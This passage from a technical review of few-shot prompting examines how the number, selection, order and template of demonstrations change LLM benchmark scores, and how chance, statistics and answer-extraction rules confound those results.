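where V is the accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Any of the 20 demonstrations is equally likely to come third, so the step from μ₂ to μ₃ estimates the effect of a third demonstration in general. They repeated the procedure with five fresh draws of 20, which gave 100 growing sequences for each model and dataset. The sequences are not fully independent, because the 20 orders from one draw contain the same demonstrations, and at k = 20 they differ only in order.

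Schoch and Ji tested eight models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OPT, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 families, on eight datasets. On average, most of the improvement came within the first eight demonstrations and scores barely changed after that, which agrees with earlier advice to use four or eight. But scores for individual sequences of demonstrations kept rising and falling up to k = 20, and the best number of demonstrations for a given sequence could be anywhere from 1 to 20. For nearly every model and dataset, accuracy with one demonstration could be well above or well below the zero-shot score, depending on which demonstration was used.

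Schoch and Ji then tried to use the method to find good demonstrations. For Llama 2 13B on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, they picked the six demonstrations associated with the highest average accuracy and the six associated with the lowest. Within each group, the order and number of demonstrations no longer made much difference. But with two or more demonstrations, randomly chosen ones scored higher than those from the supposed best six. They reported this as a negative result and had no explanation for it.

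Another study shows whether scores dip at low shot counts when the demonstrations cover every label. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had six models sort 300 patients' messages into four levels of urgency. Their 4-shot prompt has one demonstration per level, and their 12-shot prompt adds two more per level. Four of the six models scored lower with four demonstrations than with none, but only by 0.008 to 0.030 in F1, and the confidence intervals extend about 0.05 either way for most scores. With twelve, all six scored 0.020 to 0.101 above their zero-shot results. None of them dropped as Llama 3.3 70B did on the news articles, where it fell by 0.27 and never returned to its starting score, but Zhou and Li did not test that model and used only one demonstration set.

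Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Dwivedi and Soni attribute its collapse at eight demonstrations to a prompt too long for the model's capacity. This is unlikely, because the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, eight short news items take up a tiny part of that, and it did best with twelve demonstrations on the patients' messages.

In one study, ten random demonstrations lowered a model's score, while ten chosen from its past errors left it almost unchanged. Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, tested arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. On the 200 simplest expressions, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 95.5% with no demonstrations and 80.5% with ten random ones. With ten worked solutions to expressions it had previously got wrong, it scored 94.0% in one version and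 96.0% in another. Each figure comes from a single run, but a drop of 30 answers out of 200 is too large to be explained by the sample of questions. Ten random demonstrations raised the same model's score from 36.0% to 48.5% on a harder set, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 63.5% to 90.5% on the simplest expressions.

### From dozens to thousands of examples

A model's *context window*, the number of tokens it can take in at once, limits how many demonstrations a prompt can hold. When windows of 2,048 tokens were common, the practical maximum was generally about 32, according to Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) in *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*. They built two very small models, called EVALM, with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They trained them on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them with up to 2,000 demonstrations on ten datasets. The best number of demonstrations,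 chosen for each dataset on separate validation questions, was on average about ten times the best number for OPT, a comparable model with a short window. The best prompts averaged about 12,000 tokens, far fewer than the 256,000 that EVALM could process.

Larger context windows have not changed this pattern much. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) used models with windows of up to a million tokens to translate into languages with little training data. Translation quality rose, levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, and fell near the limit of the window. The range where quality levelled off would correspond to about 530 to 2,200 answer-only demonstrations of 30 tokens each, or half as many chain-of-thought demonstrations of 60 tokens each.

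In other tests the peak came much earlier. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models up to 160 examples of software requirements, classified as either what a program should do or qualities such as speed or security. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then declined slowly. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start.

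These curves mix the effect of the number of demonstrations with the effect of which ones were chosen. For each test sentence, Tang and colleagues selected the demonstrations that shared the most distinctive words with it, so larger prompts had to include less similar demonstrations. Scores may have declined after 20 demonstrations because the models handled longer prompts badly, or because the added demonstrations were less relevant.

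Random selection avoids this, and scores can still fall. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B with random sets of 128 and 1,024 demonstrations on four tasks:

| Dataset | Task | 128 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| HellaSwag | pick the continuation of a passage | 86.6% | 77.6% |
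| Break | split a question into simple steps | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| SMCalFlow | turn a request to a digital assistant into code | 38.2% | 52.7% |

The standard deviation was always below 2 points, so the random choice of examples cannot explain the two falls or the two gains. Break and SMCalFlow require answers in a special notation, and a model can probably keep learning details of a notation from hundreds of examples. On MNLI, the choice of examples still mattered more than the number. A set of 128 demonstrations selected by the paper's method scored 77.3%, almost 16 points above the random sets of the same size.

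The benefit of more examples also depends on the model's training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on tables of data, where each example is a row with its correct class. From 8 to 512 examples, OpenAI's o3-mini improved by only about 1.8%, and its score fell between 64 and 512. GPT-5-mini improved by about 4.7%. A model with additional training on prompts of this kind improved by more than 15%, and its score was still rising at 1,024 examples. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), scores dropped sharply once the prompt held more than 900 examples, though a model with 14 billion weights was less affected than one with 7 billion. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data while the few-shot scores declined.

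Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, and length alone can lower accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) used two methods to lengthen prompts that had high-quality content. As the prompts grew, accuracy first rose, as it would with extra demonstrations, and then fell below every baseline, including a chain-of-thought prompt with no demonstrations. If length is the cause, accuracy should start to fall at a lower shot count when each demonstration is long, as chain-of-thought demonstrations tend to be.

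## How much does the score change when the number stays the same but the examples, their order or the layout differ?

Replacing the demonstrations with others of the same kind can change a score by several points, even for strong models. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which they considered the two strongest models at the time. They ran each model with eight different demonstration sets on HellaSwag, MMLU-Pro and WinoGrande. On each benchmark, a model's best and worst runs differed by 7 to 12 points.

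A range like this overstates the variation a reader should expect in a single score, because the range grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the range averages 1.13σ for two runs, 2.85σ for eight and 3.73σ for twenty. The standard deviations in the study were 2 to 4 points. With a standard deviation of 3 points, two evaluators who each picked one demonstration set at random would get scores about 3.4 points apart on average (1.13 × 3).

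### How much of the range is chance?

The WinoGrande and HellaSwag tests had only 100 questions each, so one answer was worth a full point. The MMLU-Pro test had 500 questions. A model answers some questions the same way whatever examples it is given, but on others almost any change to the prompt can change the answer, as can randomness in how the model generates text.

Suppose a share b of the m questions have unstable answers, each of which is right half of the time, independently in every run. No demonstration set is then better than any other, but the score still varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of

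σ = √(b ÷ 4m).

The table gives the ranges that chance alone would produce over eight runs, in points.

| Questions | Unstable answers | σ | Average range | Range exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 20% | 2.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 30% | 2.7 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| 500 | 30% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 100% | 2.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |

Chance could produce most of the ranges reported on 100 questions, but it is a less plausible explanation for the MMLU-Pro results. All six ranges in the study were at least 7 points. With 500 questions, chance alone would produce an average range below 7 points, even if every answer had a 50% chance of being correct. The MMLU-Pro results are therefore good evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters, while the other two benchmarks add little evidence.

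Li and colleagues used a paired t-test to check whether the difference between each model's best and worst runs on the same questions was larger than random variation would explain. All six p-values were below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But the test assumes that the researcher picked the two runs in advance, and the best and worst runs are the furthest apart of the 28 possible pairs among eight runs. For two runs picked in advance, a difference counts as significant above roughly 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score due to chance. If the demonstrations made no difference, the best and worst of eight runs would still differ by 2.85σ on average, so about half of all such comparisons would come out as significant.

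A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, which gives 0.05 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.0018. Two of the six results, both ranges of 12 points, fall below that threshold, with p-values under 0.001. The other four p-values lie between 0.014 and 0.047.

The study did not repeat runs with the same demonstration set, so it did not measure random variation directly. Zheng and colleagues did, running each setting three times at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, repeated scores were identical. At 1, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8-shot GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On 100 questions instead of GSM8K's 1,319, the standard deviation would be √(1,319 ÷ 100) ≈ 3.6 times as large, or about 2.9 points, and eight runs with an identical prompt would have an average range of about 8 points.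 This estimate is rough because it is based on only three runs, but it is close to the ranges in the table.

### Do the same examples suit every model?

If a demonstration set raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between models would stay fair. Li and colleagues checked this by correlating models' scores across demonstration sets. A correlation near 1 means the same sets help both models, and a negative correlation means sets that help one model tend to hurt the other. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the correlations were fairly low, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B had a moderately strong negative correlation.

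Random variation also lowers correlations, so a low correlation does not prove that the best examples differ between models. If chance accounts for half of the variance in each model's scores, the measured correlation will be about half the true one, and two models that respond to the examples in exactly the same way will show a correlation of about 0.5.

The small number of runs also makes the estimates imprecise. With eight runs, a correlation has to lie beyond ±0.71 to differ significantly from zero. For changes in the option labels and the task description, the study gives 24 correlations between pairs of models, ranging from −0.31 to 0.48 and averaging about 0.1. If each is based on eight runs, none is significant by itself. Correlations like these could arise because different models score best with different labels and descriptions, or because the same ones work best for all the models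 but the scores are noisy.

Li and colleagues also ranked seven models with 7 to 14 billion weights on HellaSwag in nine setups. Three setups varied the demonstrations, three the option labels and three the task descriptions. Qwen2.5-7B placed between first and sixth. That range covers all nine setups, so changing only the demonstrations may have shifted its rank less. Rankings also magnify small score differences. If seven models score within a few points of each other on 100 questions, three or four changed answers can move a model several places.

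### Twenty sets of three examples

Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on 47 forms, using 20 different sets of three demonstrations. The models had to find the fields in each form's text, such as a date or a sponsor's name, and the value entered in each field. Anvari removed the randomness in text generation by always taking the most probable token.

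Anvari rated the complexity of each form that could be used as a demonstration by eight features, including its number of fields and the length of its text. Each set had three forms, all from the simplest quarter, all from the middle half or all from the most complex quarter, except for mixed sets, which had one form from each group. There were five sets of each type, and no form appeared in more than one set. Anvari chose all the sets before running the models.

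The score is a word-level F1, which measures how much the words in the model's value for each field overlap with those in the correct value. A missing field scores zero. The brackets show the range of scores across the sets of each type.

| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 0.359 |
| Three simple forms | 0.515 (0.485–0.540) | 0.553 (0.531–0.582) |
| Three forms of middling complexity | 0.579 (0.537–0.618) | 0.583 (0.553–0.632) |
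| Three complex forms | 0.551 (0.530–0.567) | 0.570 (0.522–0.604) |
| One of each | 0.544 (0.532–0.560) | 0.582 (0.547–0.600) |

Demonstrations helped or hurt Qwen2.5-7B depending on the choice of forms. The worst set lowered its score by 0.067 and the best raised it by 0.066. All five sets of simple forms lowered its score. Llama 3 8B was much weaker without demonstrations, and every set raised its score by at least 0.16.

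The choice of examples also mattered more than their number. In the main experiment, which used one group of examples, Qwen2.5-7B's scores with zero, one, two and three examples were all within 0.02 of each other. Across 19 different sets of three, its scores differed by up to 0.133. Comparing 19 scores instead of four would by itself make the range about 1.8 times as wide, but it was nearly seven times as wide.

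The table has only 19 sets for Qwen2.5-7B because Anvari left one set of complex forms out of the averages. That set and the test form together exceeded the limit of 8,192 tokens, so the program cut off part of the test form in all 47 cases. An evaluator who did not check for this would have counted the missing fields as the model's errors.

Forms of medium complexity seem to make better examples than simple ones, although five sets of each type are few. The average scores differ by 3.4 standard errors for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 for Llama 3 8B, but both models were given the same sets, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Scores still varied by about 0.08 among the medium-complexity sets for each model, so choosing examples by complexity leaves much of the variation. All the sets were tested on the same 47 forms, and other sets might do better on a different sample.

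### Benchmarks with one set and benchmarks with many

The effect on a benchmark's overall score depends on how many sets of examples the benchmark uses. A GSM8K test with the standard eight examples puts the same eight before every question, so a set that suits a model badly lowers the whole score. MMLU has a separate set for each of its 57 subjects, and BBH has one for each of its 23 tasks. The examples may suit a model badly in law but well in geography, and these effects can partly cancel out in the overall score.

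Suppose each set shifts the score on its own questions with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently of the others, and all subjects or tasks count equally. The overall score then has a standard deviation of

- 3 points on GSM8K, with one set
- 3 ÷ √23 ≈ 0.6 points on BBH
- 3 ÷ √57 ≈ 0.4 points on MMLU.

The real figures for BBH and MMLU are probably higher, because the example sets share features. For example, one research group wrote all the BBH solutions, so a model that handles their style badly may lose points on many tasks at once. Still, a result on a single MMLU subject is a poor guide to how far the full MMLU score would change. Li and colleagues propose extending the same idea by drawing new demonstrations for every test question.

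### The same examples in a different order

Researchers who replace a whole demonstration set change the order of the examples as well. The deviation e(D) from the previous section therefore has two parts:

e(D) = c(S) + o(D).

c(S) is the effect of the examples S, averaged over all their orders, and o(D) is the further effect of the particular order in D. Measuring o(D) requires using the same examples in different orders. Five examples have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and eight have 40,320.

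An informal experiment on several MMLU subjects compared two of the 120 possible orders of five examples. The experiment gave leading base models with up to 7 billion parameters the same examples in the order A, B, C, D, E in one run and D, C, E, A, B in the other. It repeated this comparison with eight prompt templates, which ranged from the bare question to versions with labels for the question and the choices. Scores for the two orders differed by up to 3 points.

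The 3-point difference is the largest of at least eight, so the typical difference was smaller. If the eight comparisons for one model were independent, the largest difference would average about 2.5 times the standard deviation between orders, so 3 points would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. This is less than the 2 to 4 points that Li and colleagues measured for whole sets of examples, as expected if order is only part of the effect, but the models and questions were different. Comparing two orders also doesn't show how low the score would be with the worst of the 120 orders.

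The order of the answer options can also affect the score. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) found that rearranging them changed accuracy by up to 6.1% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. Published benchmarks usually fix the order of the options, so two evaluators are less likely to differ on it than on the order of the examples.

### Changing the labels in the template

Changing the template can change a score even when the examples and their order stay the same. Zheng and colleagues compared two templates that differ only in their labels. One labels only the answer, with "Answer:", and the other puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. They tested seven models, using five examples on MMLU and one on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. LLaMA-65B, Llama 2-70B and code-davinci-002 are base models. All scores are percentages.

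| Model | TriviaQA, "Answer:" | TriviaQA, "Q:" and "A:" | MMLU, "Answer:" | MMLU, "Q:" and "A:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 75.4 | 73.4 | 60.1 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | 74.0 | 55.5 | 67.8 | 64.8 |
| code-davinci-002 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 |

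Llama 2-70B lost 18.5 points on TriviaQA in the second run, probably because it often failed to give its answer in a form that the scoring program accepted. The program checks the output against a list of accepted answers, and a single demonstration may not have been enough to establish the expected format. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop, because the labels contain no information about the answers. The scores alone cannot confirm the formatting explanation, and Zheng and colleagues do not give a cause.

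They conclude that the two open models, LLaMA-65B and Llama 2-70B, are more sensitive to the template than OpenAI's models. This holds on MMLU, where the open models lost 4.4 and 3.0 points with the "Q:" and "A:" labels, while no OpenAI model changed by more than 1.7. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance would explain only a fraction of a point. On TriviaQA, only Llama 2-70B supports the conclusion, because GPT-3.5 Turbo changed by 5.4 points and LLaMA-65B by only 2.0. Base models are not always more sensitive, since code-davinci-002, a base model, changed by at most 0.3 points on either benchmark.

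No template was best for every model. The "Q:" and "A:" labels that greatly lowered Llama 2-70B's score on TriviaQA raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's. In their main results, Zheng and colleagues used the better template for Llama 2-70B on both benchmarks and for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, and marked these scores as coming from optimised prompts. They kept the "Q:" and "A:" labels for the OpenAI models, even where the other template gave higher scores.

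### Rewording the instruction

The template also includes the instruction at the top of the prompt, which evaluators word in many ways. Nalbandyan and colleagues report that simple paraphrases changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by up to 10%. *State of What Art?* (2024) describes a much larger collection of paraphrases, which a language model wrote for tasks from the BBH and LMENTRY benchmarks. Rewording alone could greatly change a model's score and ranking.

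A paraphrase can also change the task by accident, and a lower score then doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording. For *State of What Art?*, human annotators checked every paraphrase and accepted 2,209 of the 2,615 for BBH (about 84%) and 90% of those for LMENTRY.

Demonstrations make the score depend less on how the instruction is worded. *Auto-Instruct* (2023) compares many machine-written instructions for each task in a range from Super-NaturalInstructions. The figures are standard deviations across instructions for the same task, in points of ROUGE-L, the benchmark's measure of overlap with a reference answer.

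| Prompt | Median task | Most sensitive quarter of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.2 | 6.9 or more |
| Few-shot | 3.1 | 5.7 or more |

Demonstrations reduced the standard deviation for the median task by about a quarter. This is plausible because the examples show what the instruction describes, so a model can follow them when the wording is unclear. On many tasks, however, the choice of instruction still changed the score by ten points or more. An average over a hundred tasks, each with its own instruction, would vary far less than these single-task scores, for the same reason that MMLU's average over 57 subjects does.

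### Layout and newer models

Recent reasoning models seem to be less sensitive to the template on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Runs with the same implementation varied about as much, so these results give no reason to attribute the difference to the prompt. The study by Li and colleagues did not include this comparison with runs of the same implementation.

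Epoch AI's comparison could easily have missed a real prompt effect of 3 or 4 points, because at 77% accuracy a score on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198) ≈ 3.0 points. Epoch AI also changed the temperature together with the prompt, and the two effects could have partly cancelled.

Evaluators use different templates for GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI lists those in four evaluation libraries, none of which contains a demonstration. The LM Evaluation Harness ends its prompt with an instruction to think step by step, and sets the temperature to 0 for models it reaches over the internet. OpenAI's simple-evals also includes an instruction to reason step by step, but specifies the wording of the response's last line and uses a temperature of 0.5. The script that OpenAI published with gpt-oss requests only the letter of the answer and uses a temperature of 1.0. Groq's openbench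 specifies the last line without requesting reasoning. Even so, the GPQA-Diamond scores that developers report match those from independent runs.

The setup still affects scores a lot when a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. The agent's prompts and tools are supplied by software called a scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

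Small samples also make it hard to find the best template for a model. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes when researchers repeat the comparison under other conditions, especially if they test each prompt on few questions. The paper proposes ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus a margin for uncertainty. A prompt with a high but erratic score can then rank below one with a slightly lower but steadier score. This method made the selection more stable where scores varied a lot and remained competitive where they did not.

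## Do examples teach the task or only the answer format?

Demonstrations could raise a score in two ways. The model may learn the task from them, or it may already be able to do the task and only learn from them which task the evaluator means and what an answer should look like. Brown and colleagues left this question open in 2020. An ordinary few-shot score can't separate the two effects, because good demonstrations show the task and the format together. Researchers have therefore corrupted one part of the demonstrations at a time and measured how the score changed.

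Suppose the task is to label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and one demonstration pairs "The soup was cold" with "negative". Changing that label to "positive" keeps the answer format but makes the example wrong. Wrong labels like this one should lower accuracy more if examples teach the task than if they teach only the format.

| Change to the demonstrations | If the model learns the task from them | If they only show the format |
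|---|---|---|
| Random labels | large drop | little change |
| Reversed labels, with two possible labels | score below 50% | little change |
| Wrong reasoning before a correct answer | large drop | little change |
| Masked questions | large drop | little change |
| Masked closing phrase, such as "The answer is" | little change | drop, if the answers become harder to extract |

Another way to test this is to use a scoring program that can read answers in other formats. If examples only show the format, zero-shot prompts should then score as well as few-shot prompts. Examples may also help the same model with both the task and the format.

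### Random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every label with one picked at random from the possible labels. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, but together they don't show which inputs belong with which label.

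Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In further tests on two of the models, even demonstrations with only wrong labels gave better scores than no demonstrations. With these demonstrations, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

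Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the program compared the probabilities of the possible labels, as harnesses normally do. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels gave scores about as low as no demonstrations, or lower. The models evidently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of input text, the possible labels and the format that pairs them. A few demonstrations are enough to provide this information, which may be why scores in this study barely rose after the eighth.

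The kind of text in the examples matters even when all the labels are correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes correct demonstrations that led models to wrong answers in sentiment analysis, logical reasoning and arithmetic word problems because the inputs in the demonstrations did not match the test questions.

The small average drops that random labels caused in the 2022 results should be interpreted with caution. Several models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For example, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of sentences from financial news.

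Reversed labels, unlike random ones, give a model a rule to follow. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in every demonstration but left the correct answers to the test questions unchanged. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six datasets. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the reversed labels perfectly. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, which is consistent with the earlier results of Min and colleagues.

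Some large models can learn a rule from few-shot examples, even one that contradicts what they learned in training. Standard benchmarks rarely require this, because their labels have their usual meanings.

### Wrong reasoning on BBH

A model could learn much more from a chain-of-thought demonstration than from a single label. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* tested whether the reasoning in these demonstrations has to be valid. It rewrote the reasoning in the three demonstrations for each BBH task so that the steps made no sense but still reached the correct answer. In a date problem, for example, the new reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

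Averaged over all the tasks, Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, scored highest with demonstrations that included valid reasoning, slightly lower with invalid reasoning, and lowest with answers alone. Results varied a lot between tasks, and neither kind of reasoning was always better.

The study also found mistakes in the standard BBH demonstrations for at least three tasks. One solution multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123, but the first number should have been −41. Suzgun and colleagues, who wrote the demonstrations, accepted the corrections. Evaluators who copied the set earlier may still be using the uncorrected version.

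These results show that Codex didn't need valid logic in its demonstrations, but it may still have learned something from them. The invalid solution for Boolean expressions, for instance, begins by correctly stating the order of operations before it goes wrong. All the invalid solutions also show the model to write out steps before answering, and this alone may account for much of the advantage over answer-only demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt that asked for steps would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

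### Boxed answers on GSM8K

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In every prompt, zero-shot or few-shot, they asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, using the typesetting command `\boxed{}`.

The experiments used instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Ministral-8B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. The questions were the GSM8K test set and the 5,000 problems of MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions. The first GSM8K comparisons used the standard eight demonstrations.

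At first, demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K. But the evaluation programs OpenCompass and Open-Instruct take the last number in the output as the model's answer, wherever the box is. An invented answer to the baker problem from the start of this report shows what can go wrong:

```
The baker makes 4 × 6 = 24 rolls and sells 9, so \boxed{15} of the 24 rolls are left.
```

The answer in the box is correct, but the last number is 24, so the program marks the answer wrong. After demonstrations that end with "So the answer is" and a number, the model is more likely to write:

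```
4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. So the answer is \boxed{15}.
```

Now the last number is 15, so the model's answer is marked correct, although its arithmetic was the same. In a real case from the study, a model correctly worked out that a walker needed a speed of 6 and put the 6 in the box, but the program extracted 12.

Cheng and colleagues changed the rule so that it took the number in the box. They give exact scores, as percentages, for the instruction-tuned and base versions of the largest Qwen2.5 model.

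| Test | Extraction rule | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, zero-shot | last number | 84.69 | 91.58 |
| GSM8K, zero-shot | number in the box | 90.27 | 95.83 |
| GSM8K, 8-shot | last number | 90.52 | 95.75 |
| MATH, zero-shot | – | 70.60 | 81.64 |
| MATH, 8-shot | – | 75.82 | 81.30 |

The instruction-tuned model's GSM8K scores correspond to 1,263 correct answers with eight demonstrations and 1,208 without. The new rule counted 56 more answers in the same zero-shot outputs as correct, bringing their total to 1,264. The resulting one-problem zero-shot lead matters less than the fact that a change in scoring alone erased the 55-problem lead of the eight-shot prompt.

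Zero-shot prompts also scored higher for the other models in this comparison. However, Cheng and colleagues still applied the old rule to the few-shot outputs, so the comparison slightly favors zero-shot if that rule missed any correct few-shot answers. They used the new rule for both in their later tests of selection methods.

Taking the last number as the answer gave the highest score of the three rules that Verma compared on GSM8K, but it fails when the prompt asks for the answer in one place and the program extracts it from another. This mismatch can also lower few-shot scores instead of zero-shot ones, as it did with Dwivedi and Soni's first parser.

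### Masked, selected and scrambled examples

To find out which part of a demonstration helped with the format, Cheng and colleagues replaced parts of the eight GSM8K demonstrations with "xxx", keeping the last-number rule. They masked the questions first, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase too. Scores fell with each step and returned to the zero-shot level when everything was masked.

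The closing phrase helped even when the rest was masked. This is good evidence for the format explanation, because "So the answer is" can't teach a model arithmetic. The drop after masking the reasoning is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost either useful reasoning or a more complete example of how a solution should look and end. Scoring the masked runs by the number in the box would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

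The eight standard demonstrations may not have been good enough, so Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations from the training problems, including random choice, similarity to the test question, variety, and a preference for solutions with many steps. Most gave scores about equal to the zero-shot score or lower. They also varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, choosing four or six demonstrations with many steps raised the score slightly above zero-shot, by about 0.2 points, or two to three problems. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot scores were lower than zero-shot.

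Example solutions written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than the standard ones but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B on MATH, which scored higher with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with the zero-shot prompt.

In the noise tests, Cheng and colleagues kept the questions in the demonstrations but corrupted the solutions by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. They tested both the standard solutions and those from the two stronger models, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. In most cases the score changed little. The largest model sometimes did as well or slightly better with half of each solution replaced by "XXX".

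Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. They also measured attention, which is how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one, and found that attention to the demonstrations was low in Qwen2.5-7B. The attention result adds little support because it comes from a single model, and low attention to a long stretch of text doesn't prove that the text had no effect.

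Their error counts show that it is too strong to say the model ignores demonstrations. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were in both lists. The demonstrations turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones, which together make up about 14% of the problems. The model always picked the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

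### Models that still gained

Even after the correction, Cheng and colleagues found clear gains from demonstrations for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without demonstrations.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is newer than Llama 2 7B but much smaller, so size alone doesn't explain this split. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that eight more add nothing, while older and weaker models still need examples of the intermediate steps. This would also explain why chain-of-thought examples helped the models of 2022 so much.

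The general claim that demonstrations don't improve the reasoning of strong models is partly circular, because the paper defines a strong model as one that scores higher without demonstrations than with them. The informative finding is that many ordinary instruction-tuned models from 2024 met this definition.

The weaker models' gains may not come entirely from better reasoning either. Cheng and colleagues argue that they do because the scoring had been corrected, but this follows only if the corrected program recognized every right answer. A weak model may leave its answer out of the box, repeat itself or go on to another question, and few-shot examples could help it avoid all three.

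The same doubt applies to base models. In the table above, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B gained 5.2 points from demonstrations on MATH, while the instruction-tuned version gained nothing. On GSM8K, correcting the extraction rule removed almost all of the base model's gain. Cheng and colleagues tried other base models early on but switched to instruction-tuned ones because the base models often repeated themselves or added questions of their own. Demonstrations may help a base model on MATH by showing it how to finish a solution, helping it solve the problem, or both. We can't tell which from one base model's result, and few-shot tests are now used mainly on base models.

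The study always used the most probable token, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations make answers more consistent at higher sampling temperatures. It also didn't test reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, although it cites DeepSeek's report that few-shot prompts can lower that model's performance.

Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. An appendix adds tests of logic, reading and common sense, in which demonstrations did great damage. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, in percent:

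| Test | Model | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 7B | 25.14 | 79.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72B | 81.24 | 84.93 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 7B | 3.72 | 71.75 |
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 72B | 36.92 | 84.24 |
| LogiQA | 72B | 12.66 | 62.96 |

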